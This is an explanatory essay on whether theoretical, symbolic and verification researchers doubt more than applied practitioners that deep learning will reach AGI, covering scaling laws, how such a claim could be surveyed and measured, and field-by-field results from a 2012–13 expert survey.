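# Does theoretical orientation predict skepticism that deep learning will reach general intelligence?

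## The claim and the researchers it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to build it, mainly with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning can produce AGI. A common claim is that theoretical computer scientists and researchers in symbolic reasoning or formal verification are more skeptical than applied practitioners that it can.

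The claim has a factual part and an explanatory part. The factual part is that theorists are more skeptical than the researchers they are compared with. The explanatory part gives a reason, usually tradition or exposure. If the reason is tradition, theorists learned to trust definitions and proofs, and they hold neural networks to that standard, which the networks don't meet. If it is exposure, theorists have spent less time training and testing these systems as they grew, so they have seen less of the effects of scale. Both explanations assume the factual part is true, but it could be true even if both are wrong, since theorists might be more skeptical for an unrelated reason, such as age or employer. Skepticism also has more than one meaning here, because a person can think deep learning is insufficient and still expect AGI soon by another route.

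AGI is also loosely defined. "Nearly all cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks count, and whether the standard is an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Some prominent researchers dislike the term. BetaKit reported that Sutton does, in *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. He works on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. The verification researcher Joseph Sifakis (2023) called the term ill-defined in *AI*, a lecture in Vienna. So a researcher who says that deep learning will not reach AGI may be objecting to the term as much as to the method.

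### Deep learning and scaling

A neural network is a series of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. To train the network, an engineer feeds it examples and uses a formula, the loss, to measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. A computer then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text in this way, without anyone writing rules of grammar into them.

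Scaling means using more computation, more data and more weights while leaving the methods largely as they are. Deng and Li (2025), in *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism*, trace the success of LLMs to "scaling laws", the regularity that performance improves as those quantities grow. For computation, the usual form is a power law:

L = a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computation used in training, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of past runs, and L is the reducible part of the loss. No model can eliminate the rest of the loss, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. If b = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies L by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which reduces it by about 11%. A hundred times the computation reduces L by about 21%, and halving L takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computation.

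An optimist can take this curve to mean that models will keep improving steadily without new ideas, and a pessimist can take it to mean that further improvement will soon become absurdly expensive. The formula does not settle which is right, partly because L measures prediction error, not ability. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post of late 2023, that progress had been almost entirely empirical, and that nobody understood deep learning well enough to predict which capabilities would emerge at which scale.

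Scarce data are a further difficulty. Deng and Li hold that scaling laws work only where data are abundant, and that LLMs often fail at complex multi-step reasoning where data are scarce. In *Will scaling work*, an essay written as a dialogue, the skeptic argues that the world has 100,000 times less data than the laws require, and that more efficient algorithms and reuse of the same text cannot close such a gap. The believer finds this an odd position for a skeptic, because anyone who objects only to the shortage of data has granted that the method would otherwise work.

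Much of the dispute is about whether the gains from scaling would ever be sufficient for general intelligence, which the curve does not describe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, distinguishes this question from whether scaling will continue to deliver gains. A researcher can accept every measured point on the curve and still deny that scaling is sufficient. Others take an intermediate position, expecting deep learning to reach general intelligence with targeted additions, such as combining networks more closely with symbolic reasoning, or the different training scheme that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022.

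### What the researchers do all day

Theoretical computer scientists study what algorithms can and cannot do, and how much time, memory or data a problem requires. They define a problem exactly, guess what is true of it, and try to prove or refute the guess. Much of this work needs no running program. Success is a correct proof of something that other theorists find important or surprising. *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, by Woodruff, describes a trial at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, in which authors could have an LLM review their papers before submission. The organizers chose a tool tuned for checking mathematical rigor, which suggests that theorists fear errors in rigor most. Theorists earn recognition mainly through published papers, according to Devic in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*. He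 decided against a postdoctoral post in theory partly because he thinks AI is making those papers less valuable.

Researchers in symbolic reasoning build systems that store knowledge in explicit symbols and draw conclusions from it by stated rules. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with connectionism, which is modeled on networks of brain cells and relies on signals passing through a network instead of logical inference. Symbolic researchers spend their time choosing a representation, writing rules, and building software that applies them. They count a system as successful when it gives a right answer with a chain of reasons that a person can inspect. The boldest statement of the symbolic program, made in 1976 and quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means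 for general intelligent action". Read strictly, "necessary" rules out any intelligence that works without symbols. It would not rule out deep learning, since the same work reports that researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside LLMs that nobody had put there.

Verification researchers try to prove that a program or circuit does what its specification demands. Autexier, of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, says the work lies in writing the specification, finding the intermediate statements (lemmas) that a proof needs, and guiding the proof software. Once a proof exists, checking it is easy. Another technique, model checking, uses a computer to search the possible behaviors of a system, or often of a simplified model of it, for one that breaks the specification. Researchers in this field want either a guarantee that covers every permitted input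 or a counterexample that exposes a fault. A high score on a test set is neither, because a serious failure may lie outside the test.

Applied practitioners collect data, choose a network design, train the network, test it on examples it has not seen, and put it into a product. They count better test results as success. They can work without what theorists call a guarantee. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) describes a guarantee as a mathematically certain statement about how an algorithm behaves, such as that, with enough time, it will find a classifier no worse than the best one in its class. The article observes that many of the best-performing algorithms of its day had no such guarantee.

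An earlier set of slides by LeCun (2007) sharply contrasts neural networks with the methods that theorists then preferred. The slides list error rates on images of 20.8% for one neural network and 26.0% for a smaller one. The theorists' methods have a convex loss, which means that training cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. LeCun remarked that convexity and the theoretical bounds did not seem to help on a cluttered set of images. A support vector machine, the best known of the convex methods, did work on those images once he used it to replace the last layer of a neural network. He granted that the standard way of training networks had no good theoretical guarantees, but he did not see this as a reason to give it up.

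### Why the theoretical side is not one group

The claim puts theorists, symbolic researchers and verification researchers on the same side, but they have less in common than this implies. Much of symbolic AI is applied engineering. In *Machine Learning in Symbolic Computation*, a talk subtitled "A Skeptical Perspective", Kohlhase (2026) assigns symbolic methods to tasks that need very high precision over perhaps a thousand concepts, such as machinery control and medical technology. He assigns statistical methods to tasks that must cover a million concepts and can tolerate mistakes, such as machine translation for the public. His own projects include partly automating the decisions of register courts. Much like a deep learning engineer, a researcher doing such work has to satisfy users and is judged by measured results.

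Verification has also long had practical uses. Sifakis, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson won the 2007 Turing Award for model checking. In *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*, Calude (2019) read Sifakis the citation, which describes a quality assurance process and credits the winners with taking it beyond a theoretical technique.

Learning theory is also hard to classify, because it is as abstract as anything in computer science but some of it is about neural networks. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi studied the worry that training might get stuck at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. He proved that every local minimum is also a global minimum for deep linear networks, which omit the nonlinear step between layers, when the loss is squared error. The result favors deep learning, although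 Kawaguchi concedes that a gap remains between theory and practice. Anyone comparing theorists with other researchers must decide whether to count him as a theorist, and that choice could change the outcome of the comparison.

*More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts on the risks of future systems, divides the field differently, into an Engineering worldview and a Philosophy worldview. The Philosophy worldview gives more weight to thought experiments and less to empirical data. Being "theoretical" in this sense is different from proving theorems, but loose versions of the claim treat them as the same trait.

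### Who has made the claim

No well-known paper seems to name the groups, claim that they differ and defend that claim. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) made a loosely related conjecture, that experts in AI and robotics who do not specialize in AGI would be more cautious in their forecasts than those who do. That comparison divides experts by their interest in AGI, and either group can include both theorists and practitioners.

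*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on an effective altruism forum, comes closer to the claim. Its author, who has studied and used deep learning models, argues that the people who build them work largely by experiment and rules of thumb, because the mathematics that would explain the models' success lags far behind. Their forecasts of AGI may therefore rest on the same impression of rapid progress that a layperson has. This is a reason to give practitioners' forecasts less weight, but it is not evidence that theorists as a group believe anything different.

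Researchers' first-hand remarks are closer to evidence. In the comments under Aaronson's post on being wrong, the learning theorist Misha Belkin attributed his own former doubt to theory. He recalled that around 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". Aaronson himself had said in 2009 that human-level AI might be thousands of years away for all he knew, though he knew of no principle against it. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw the empirical case, and took a job at OpenAI. He added that many of his academic colleagues remained confident that LLMs would soon plateau.

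But these recollections are weak evidence of a difference between groups, because, as Aaronson points out, most AI experts missed the boom too. Another commenter, who had applied neural networks to particle physics twenty years earlier, would never have predicted ChatGPT either.

Among verification researchers, Sifakis is the clearest skeptic. His Vienna lecture describes a confused debate in which one side believes that machine learning and its further development will yield AGI. In a 2024 conference talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the field still has only weak AI, which supplies building blocks for intelligent systems. Science and Technology Daily (2025) quotes him as expecting the leap to AGI when autonomous systems go beyond machine learning frameworks. So he doubts that deep learning is sufficient but does not rule out AGI. Martin Kleppmann, who expects verification to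 become mainstream, takes a similar view of LLMs as imprecise and probabilistic in *Prediction* (2025). He does not predict that LLMs will fail, and concludes that proofs and LLMs will complement each other.

Many individuals don't fit the claimed pattern. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Marcus reports with approval that Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, does not believe LLMs are remotely close to AGI. LeCun, an empiricist in 2007, now looks to a new training scheme. Several theorists, by contrast, have become hard to describe as skeptics. Boaz Barak wrote in early 2026 that capabilities were still improving exponentially. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson called this the last year of theoretical computer science in its familiar style. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, finds it undeniable that AI models have solved major mathematical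 problems. These theorists concede a great deal about what the systems can do, though none of these remarks is a forecast of AGI. Even Kohlhase told his audience that the skeptical view he had promised them was becoming "harder and harder to maintain", and he declined to make predictions.

### Whose opinion should count as expert

The claim matters because people outside the field rely on expert opinion about AGI and must decide who counts as an expert. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) points out that AI researchers are typically experts in one branch, such as knowledge representation or computer vision, and argues that this does not make them experts in AI safety. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of AGI. A specialist in logic may know little about how large networks behave, and even an engineer who trains them may not know their limits.

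The forum post proposes trusting practitioners less, but its readers found a flaw in that. One argued that if lacking a theory is a reason to distrust a forecaster, then having one must be a reason to trust them, and fifty years ago that rule would have favored the experts on symbolic AI, whose timelines didn't deserve trust. Another observed that ignorance among experts should make everyone less certain, including the person who doubts them, so it doesn't support a confident forecast that AGI is far away.

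How much weight the skeptics deserve thus depends on why theorists doubt more. If they doubt more because they know of results that limit what deep learning can do, a survey of practitioners will be too optimistic. If they doubt more because they have not watched the systems improve, including them will make a survey too pessimistic. If the cause is the school they trained in, counting opinions in either group mostly measures where people trained, and only the arguments can help answer whether deep learning will reach general intelligence.

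## How the claim can be tested

To test the claim, a researcher has to decide who counts as a theorist and what counts as skepticism, and then compare people who differ in orientation but are otherwise alike. A poor choice at any step can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

### Measuring theoretical orientation

Theoretical orientation means working mainly by definition and proof, whatever the proofs are about. The easiest way to measure it is to ask researchers to place their own work on a scale from pure proof to pure experiment. They know how they spend their time, including time that never leads to a paper. But people define such categories differently. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) questioned 130 leading figures in formal methods, the field that includes formal verification. The survey's welcome page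 defined the field, yet the respondents' comments still showed at least four interpretations of it, ranging from any use of mathematics in computer science to only fully mathematical methods based on proofs.

Publication venues are public, so they can be used to classify researchers without asking them anything. This works well at the extremes, such as the theory conference STOC, where almost every paper is theoretical, but badly at the large AI conferences, which mix theory with experiments. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 56,800 papers from five of these conferences as theoretical or empirical. The theoretical share fell from 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024, because empirical work grew faster. If both kinds of paper have similar numbers of authors, a random sample of 1,000 authors from 2024 would contain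 only about 60 theorists. Verification researchers are also hard to find. Garavel and colleagues complain that arXiv, the server where many computer scientists post their papers, files formal methods under either logic or software engineering, although parts of the field fit neither.

A learned society can supply a list of members to sample, and often statistics to check the sample against. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) checked their sample against figures from the Association for Computational Linguistics in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. However, membership shows an interest in a subject and is weak evidence of how a person works. The survey instead defined its target population as people who had published at least two papers at the association's venues within three years.

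The share of a person's papers that contain proofs comes closest to the definition of orientation, and proofs can be counted. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) counts proofs per page, including those in appendices, although its data leave out purely theoretical papers. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has a checklist on which authors state whether they prove their theoretical results. The answer is "N/A" (no theoretical results) in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a mainly empirical paper, and "Yes" in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025), which has all its proofs in an appendix. A few proofs in a paper about neural networks do not make its authors theorists, so this measure needs a threshold, such as proofs of the main result in most of a person's recent papers.

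One comparison suggests that self-description and the content of papers roughly agree. Authors described 9% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2019 as mainly theoretical, and the language model used by Coakley and colleagues classified 10.3% of the accepted papers that way. They take this similarity as evidence that their method is valid, but it is fairly weak evidence because one figure covers submissions and the other covers accepted papers. Two methods could also each label 100 of the same 1,000 papers as theoretical but have only 50 of those papers in common.

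The safest approach is to combine researchers' self-descriptions with the share of proofs in their work, measure orientation on a scale rather than in two categories, and report the result for each measure separately. The subject of the proofs needs its own variable, because otherwise a learning theorist who proves theorems about neural networks would look the same as a logician who has never trained one.

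### Four beliefs that count as skepticism

A researcher may be called a skeptic for holding any of at least four beliefs. Some believe that AGI is many decades away or will never arrive, whatever the method. Some believe that scaling current methods will not produce AGI, whether or not other methods could. Some believe, more specifically, that AGI needs built-in symbolic components designed by people. Others believe that current systems are not intelligent, however well they perform.

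Someone who thinks AGI needs built-in symbolic parts should doubt that scaling present networks is enough. The reverse doesn't follow, since what is missing could be a new training scheme like LeCun's, which would still be deep learning.

Researchers can hold different combinations of beliefs about whether current systems are intelligent, whether scaling will produce AGI, and when AGI will arrive, as three invented examples show. Ilse, a complexity theorist, thinks current systems are intelligent in a limited way. She doesn't think scaling them will produce AGI, but she expects someone to invent a better training method that will within fifteen years. Tomas, who works on verification, sees no intelligence in language models but expects AGI within twenty years from a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Petra, who trains models for a company, considers current systems unintelligent.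 She believes scaling would eventually be enough, but thinks the necessary chips and power stations will take sixty years to build.

| Belief | Ilse (theory) | Tomas (verification) | Petra (applied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | No | No | Yes |
| Doubt about sufficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI needs symbolic parts | No | Yes | No |
| Current systems are not intelligent | No | Yes | Yes |

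The claim about theorists would look false in a survey with only a question about dates, because Petra would be the only skeptic, but true in a survey with only a question about scaling, because the skeptics would be Ilse and Tomas.

Real respondents also accept some claims about deep learning while rejecting others. In the NLP survey, which ran in May and June 2022, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, while 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. At least about 40% of respondents therefore saw progress toward AGI but rejected the claim about scale. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, so at least about a third rejected both the scaling claim and the need for linguistic structure. These figures are approximate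 because the percentages leave out people who took no side. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its question about scaling concerned NLP problems, not AGI.

Michael and colleagues also measured the correlations between answers, where 1 means that two answers rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Respondents who thought that a language model could understand language were more likely to see progress toward AGI (0.42) and to think that scaling is sufficient (0.30), and less likely to think that linguistic structure is necessary (−0.38). These correlations are moderate, and Michael and colleagues warn that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". Combining the answers into one skepticism score would therefore lose much of what respondents said.

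Timelines alone are especially hard to interpret. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports a poll at an AGI workshop, where 37% of the researchers expected AGI to take more than 20 years. The paper suggests that they may have been skeptical of the current general approach or believed that the field still lacks some fundamental advance. The poll results don't show which respondents held which view.

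Differing definitions can also distort the comparison. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the meaning they thought the community should adopt. This avoids an argument over definitions, but it lets two groups answer different questions. If theorists set a higher standard for AGI, they will look more skeptical than practitioners even when both expect the same machines at the same dates. A study of orientation should therefore supply a definition and let respondents reject it as a separate answer.

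### What imprecise measures do

No survey measures orientation or skepticism exactly. People misread questions, choose between neighboring answers almost at random, or would answer differently next week. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured score that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being noise. Suppose that orientation and skepticism have a true correlation of 0.40, and that a survey measures them with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7:

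observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2) = 0.40 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, which describes how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations, which describe how widely each is spread. Random noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases both standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks.

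When the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.26, the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, falls by more than half, from 16% to about 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study would need about 47 people at 0.40 and about 114 at 0.26. Adding more people makes the estimate of 0.26 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.40, a point made in an old textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*.

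A researcher who knows the reliabilities can divide by the same square root and recover 0.40. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats a warning that this correction does not replace precise measurement, though it helps show whether a low correlation comes from noise or from a real lack of association. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If some people who want to appear rigorous exaggerate both how theoretical their work is and how much they doubt deep learning, the errors are correlated and can make the observed correlation too high.

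Wrong group labels have much the same effect as noisy scores. Suppose that 70% of theorists and 50% of practitioners are skeptical, the groups are of equal size, and a survey mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other. Then 66% of those labeled theorists and 54% of those labeled practitioners would be skeptical, so the measured gap would be 12 points instead of 20. A small difference in a survey with crude field labels may therefore understate the real one, but crude labels are not themselves evidence of a larger difference.

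### How another factor can produce the difference

If a survey does find theorists more skeptical, the cause may be a confounder, which is another factor that influences both orientation and skepticism and so can create a link between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the confounder is training in symbolic AI, which 150 of 200 theorists and 50 of 200 practitioners have. In both groups, 80% of people with this training are skeptical, compared with 40% of those without it.

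| Invented example | Theorists | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolically trained | 120 of 150 skeptical (80%) | 40 of 50 skeptical (80%) |
| Other training | 20 of 50 skeptical (40%) | 60 of 150 skeptical (40%) |
| All | 140 of 200 skeptical (70%) | 100 of 200 skeptical (50%) |

In this population, theorists are 20 points more skeptical, but only because more of them trained in symbolic AI. Abstract work itself has no effect on anyone's opinion. The factual part of the claim is still true, since knowing that someone is a theorist helps to predict skepticism, but it would be false to explain that skepticism by abstract work.

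The table could look identical if its first row held people who had never trained or regularly used a large model, and lack of exposure would then seem to explain the whole result. People with symbolic training may also have had less to do with large models, so researchers who recorded training but not exposure might mistake an effect of exposure for an effect of training.

The order of events also matters. Comparing people with the same training makes sense if they trained before settling into theory or applied work. Exposure to large models often comes later. If theoretical work leads people to spend less time with these models, and this makes them doubtful, then orientation affects skepticism through exposure. Holding exposure constant would remove that effect from the results, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that orientation doesn't matter.

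Imprecise measurement makes confounding harder to remove. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The correlation between them was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 after controlling for recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation with those ratings, ice cream sales appeared to be linked to drowning independently of temperature 92% of the time.

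The same thing happens in the invented survey. Suppose its questions about training are poor and record the wrong answer for a random fifth of the people in every cell of the table. Among those recorded as symbolically trained, 77% of theorists and 63% of practitioners would be skeptical. Among those recorded as having other training, 57% of theorists and 43% of practitioners would be. A 14-point gap would remain in both groups and would look like an effect of abstract work, although the true effect is zero.

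A larger sample makes this error more likely, because it makes the spurious remainder easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often an analyst would wrongly find a separate effect when both measures had a reliability of 0.4. The rate was 48% in one case with 3,000 people and 76% in another with 30,000, even though the underlying correlations were weaker in the larger study. The usual significance threshold is meant to keep this rate at 5%. Raising the reliability to 0.8 lowered the two rates to 16% and 25%. A survey could reach that reliability by combining six parallel questions that each have a reliability of 0.4. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the effects.

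### Who answers

Even with good questions, a survey can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who do not. Selection bias arises when the way of finding respondents favors certain opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent those who are optimistic about the field's potential. Surveying the audience of an AGI workshop is an obvious example, because people who think the subject is empty have little reason to attend.

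Non-response bias arises when people who don't answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do. Suppose that half of theorists and half of practitioners are skeptical, but that skeptical theorists answer twice as often as other theorists. Two thirds of the theorists who answer will be skeptical, compared with half of the practitioners, so the survey will show a 17-point gap that doesn't exist between the full groups.

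A larger sample does not correct either bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was not a probability sample and had an average error of 37%. The smaller designed survey, with a median of 2,700 respondents, had an average error of 14%.

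The NLP survey had respondents from only about 5% of its target population. A comparison with the association's membership showed that 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members. Such an imbalance can change the results, because 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that a language model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. If the theorists in a sample were mostly European and the practitioners mostly American, a regional difference would look like a difference in orientation.

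Verification researchers will answer a long questionnaire if the organizers approach them well. Garavel and colleagues personally invited 170 experts, sent up to two reminders, and received 130 responses (76%). The median respondent spent 56 minutes on the questionnaire. The organizers had hand-picked prominent people, so the response rate among ordinary members of the field would probably be lower.

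Some experts objected to undefined words in the survey's opening questions, including "trustworthy" and "quality", and the organizers believe that these questions put a few of them off the survey. A study of theorists must avoid a similar bias, because a vague questionnaire about AGI might lose the people who care most about exact definitions, and the claim is about those people.

### The missing study

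No survey of opinion on AGI seems to have sampled theorists and verification researchers directly. Verification researchers can be reached, as shown by two surveys announced in Formal Methods Europe's *new survey papers on formal methods* (2020). Garavel and colleagues surveyed experts, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed professionals in Europe and North America. But the expert survey asked about formal methods themselves and collected no personal details, and its organizers did not try to link a person's answers across questions, so it can't be used to compare opinions by training or employer.

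A study designed to test this claim would draw authors at random from theory, verification, symbolic AI and machine learning conferences. To make the populations comparable, it could require two papers in three years, as the NLP survey did. The organizers would need to invite extra learning theorists from the machine learning conferences, because a random draw would include so few. The sample would need enough of these theorists, who do abstract work on neural networks, and enough engineers who build symbolic systems for customers. Otherwise, orientation and tradition would be so closely correlated that no analysis could separate them.

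Each person would answer questions on all four beliefs, using the same definition of AGI. Questions on training would cover the subject of the doctorate, the supervisor's field and the methods in the person's first papers. Questions on hands-on use would cover whether the person has trained a neural network, how large the biggest was, which AI systems they use each week and since when. General familiarity with AI is too vague to measure exposure. The study should not require a background in machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey whose participants needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year of relevant work. That requirement is reasonable for a survey of AI experts, but here it would exclude many of the theorists whose lack of exposure is in question.

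The analysis would also control for age, sector and country. Sector is likely to matter because theorists work mostly in universities and many practitioners work for companies that sell AI. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics said that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of industry respondents. Someone who resents that influence might also be slower to accept the firms' claims about scaling.

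A single survey cannot show whether exposure to deep learning changes minds, because people who already believe in it may choose to use it more. Interviewing the same people every year for several years would help. If exposure reduces doubt, theorists who begin using large models should become less skeptical afterward, compared with similar theorists who do not. A stronger test would give a randomly chosen half of the volunteers paid time and access to current systems, so that exposure would not depend on enthusiasm.

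Two earlier surveys could serve as partial models for a test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the same people's beliefs before and after a short reading, which produced no significant change. Months of practical work might have more effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 in which newly contacted machine learning researchers held beliefs similar to those of respondents in an earlier survey. Surveying new people each time can show whether a field's average opinion has moved, but not which individuals changed their minds.

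If tradition explains the difference in opinion, theorists and practitioners with the same training should hold similar opinions, and learning theorists should hold opinions like those of engineers in their own field. If exposure explains it, the difference should shrink among people with similar experience of large models, and people's opinions should shift after that experience changes. A difference that remained in both comparisons would suggest a cause closer to theoretical work itself, possibly knowledge of theorems about the limits of deep learning.

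### How many people the study needs

The simplest comparison requires fairly few people. Let p₁ be the share of theorists who are skeptical, p₂ the share of practitioners, and n the number of people in each group. Chance alone makes the observed difference between the groups vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

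n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 70% and 50% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90 people per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives about 93.

Smaller differences require much larger samples. Detecting 70% against 50% takes about 90 people per group, while detecting 60% against 50% takes about 385. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the 70% and 50% become 66% and 54%, and the study needs about 260 per group. Testing four beliefs also raises the chance of at least one false positive. Lowering the false-positive rate allowed for each test from 5% to 1% would raise the requirement for the original gap from 90 to about 134 per group.

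Separating the causes requires a larger sample because they overlap. In the invented table, only a quarter of the practitioners have symbolic training, so the study would have to question 360 practitioners to find 90 to compare with symbolically trained theorists. It would also have to question 360 theorists to find 90 with other training. An analysis that assumes orientation has the same effect in both rows can pool them, and would need only about 120 people per group. Adding exposure, age, sector and country increases the overlap. If these factors together accounted for three quarters of the variation in orientation, the study would need four times the original number, again about 360 per group. Any effect of orientation that remained after the controls would probably be smaller than 20 points, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

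Repeated interviews increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of the participants dropped out between one interview and the next, only 64% would complete three, so each group would need about 560 people at the start to end with 360. At the 76% response rate of the formal methods survey, that would take about 740 invitations per group. At a 5% response rate, it would take more than 11,000, which is probably more than the number of active researchers in some of these fields. Inviting more people compensates for dropouts only if people drop out at random. If skeptics lose patience with the interviews sooner than others do, the remaining group will seem to have grown more optimistic even if nobody has changed their mind.

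## Surveys by field on when general intelligence will arrive

Several surveys of AI researchers recorded answers by group. Most asked about dates, so they can help identify groups that expect general intelligence to take longer, but not groups that doubt deep learning is enough to reach it. The surveys usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. Definitions vary, but HLMI roughly means machines that can do most or all human work at least as well as people.

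### Theory-minded researchers in 2012–13

The survey with the most relevant groups is more than a decade old. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the questions to participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The table gives the years for a 50% chance.

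| Group | Responses | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2092 | 166 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2073 | 144 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2097 | 200 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2072 | 110 |

Müller and Bostrom describe the theory conference participants as mostly theory-minded, mostly not doing technical work, and often critical of large claims of easy progress in AI. Participants from the AGI conferences were committed to general intelligence as a goal, and the vast majority did technical work. The other two groups worked mainly in technical AI.

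The theory group, whose members doubted that progress would be easy, gave a median of 2048. That is eight years later than the median at the AGI conferences, where people had gathered to discuss building AGI, and close to the 2050 median of the most-cited authors, who were leading technical researchers.

The means give a different order. The theory group's mean is 20 years later than the most-cited authors', but answers varied enormously within both groups. The standard error of the difference is

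√(166²/43 + 110²/29) ≈ 33 years

The difference is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 44 years earlier to 84 years later for the theory group. With answers this scattered, a survey would need about 780 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 years.

Means are a poor summary here because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. If one person in a group of 43 answered 3000 instead of 2048, the group's mean would rise by 22 years, which is more than the whole difference.

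The averages also leave out everyone who answered "never". Seven of the 170 respondents gave that answer for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. The published table does not break these answers down by group. If all seven came from the theory conference, about a sixth of that group would have answered "never" without affecting its median or mean.

The result also depends on who counts as theoretical. Müller and Bostrom, when discussing whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, group the theory conference with the AGI conferences as "theoretical" and the Greek association with the most-cited authors as "technical". Pooling the mean dates the same way gives 2080 for the theoretical groups and 2084 for the technical ones, which makes the theorists slightly less skeptical.

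Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Here the theory conference group was less cautious, with a median answer of 60%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors.

None of these groups consists of theoretical computer scientists. The respondents at the theory conference were interested in the theory of AI, which includes much philosophy and may involve no proofs. They were not all philosophers either, since only 20 of the survey's 170 responses came from people who named philosophy as their discipline. The survey is better evidence about general critics of AI than about people who prove theorems.

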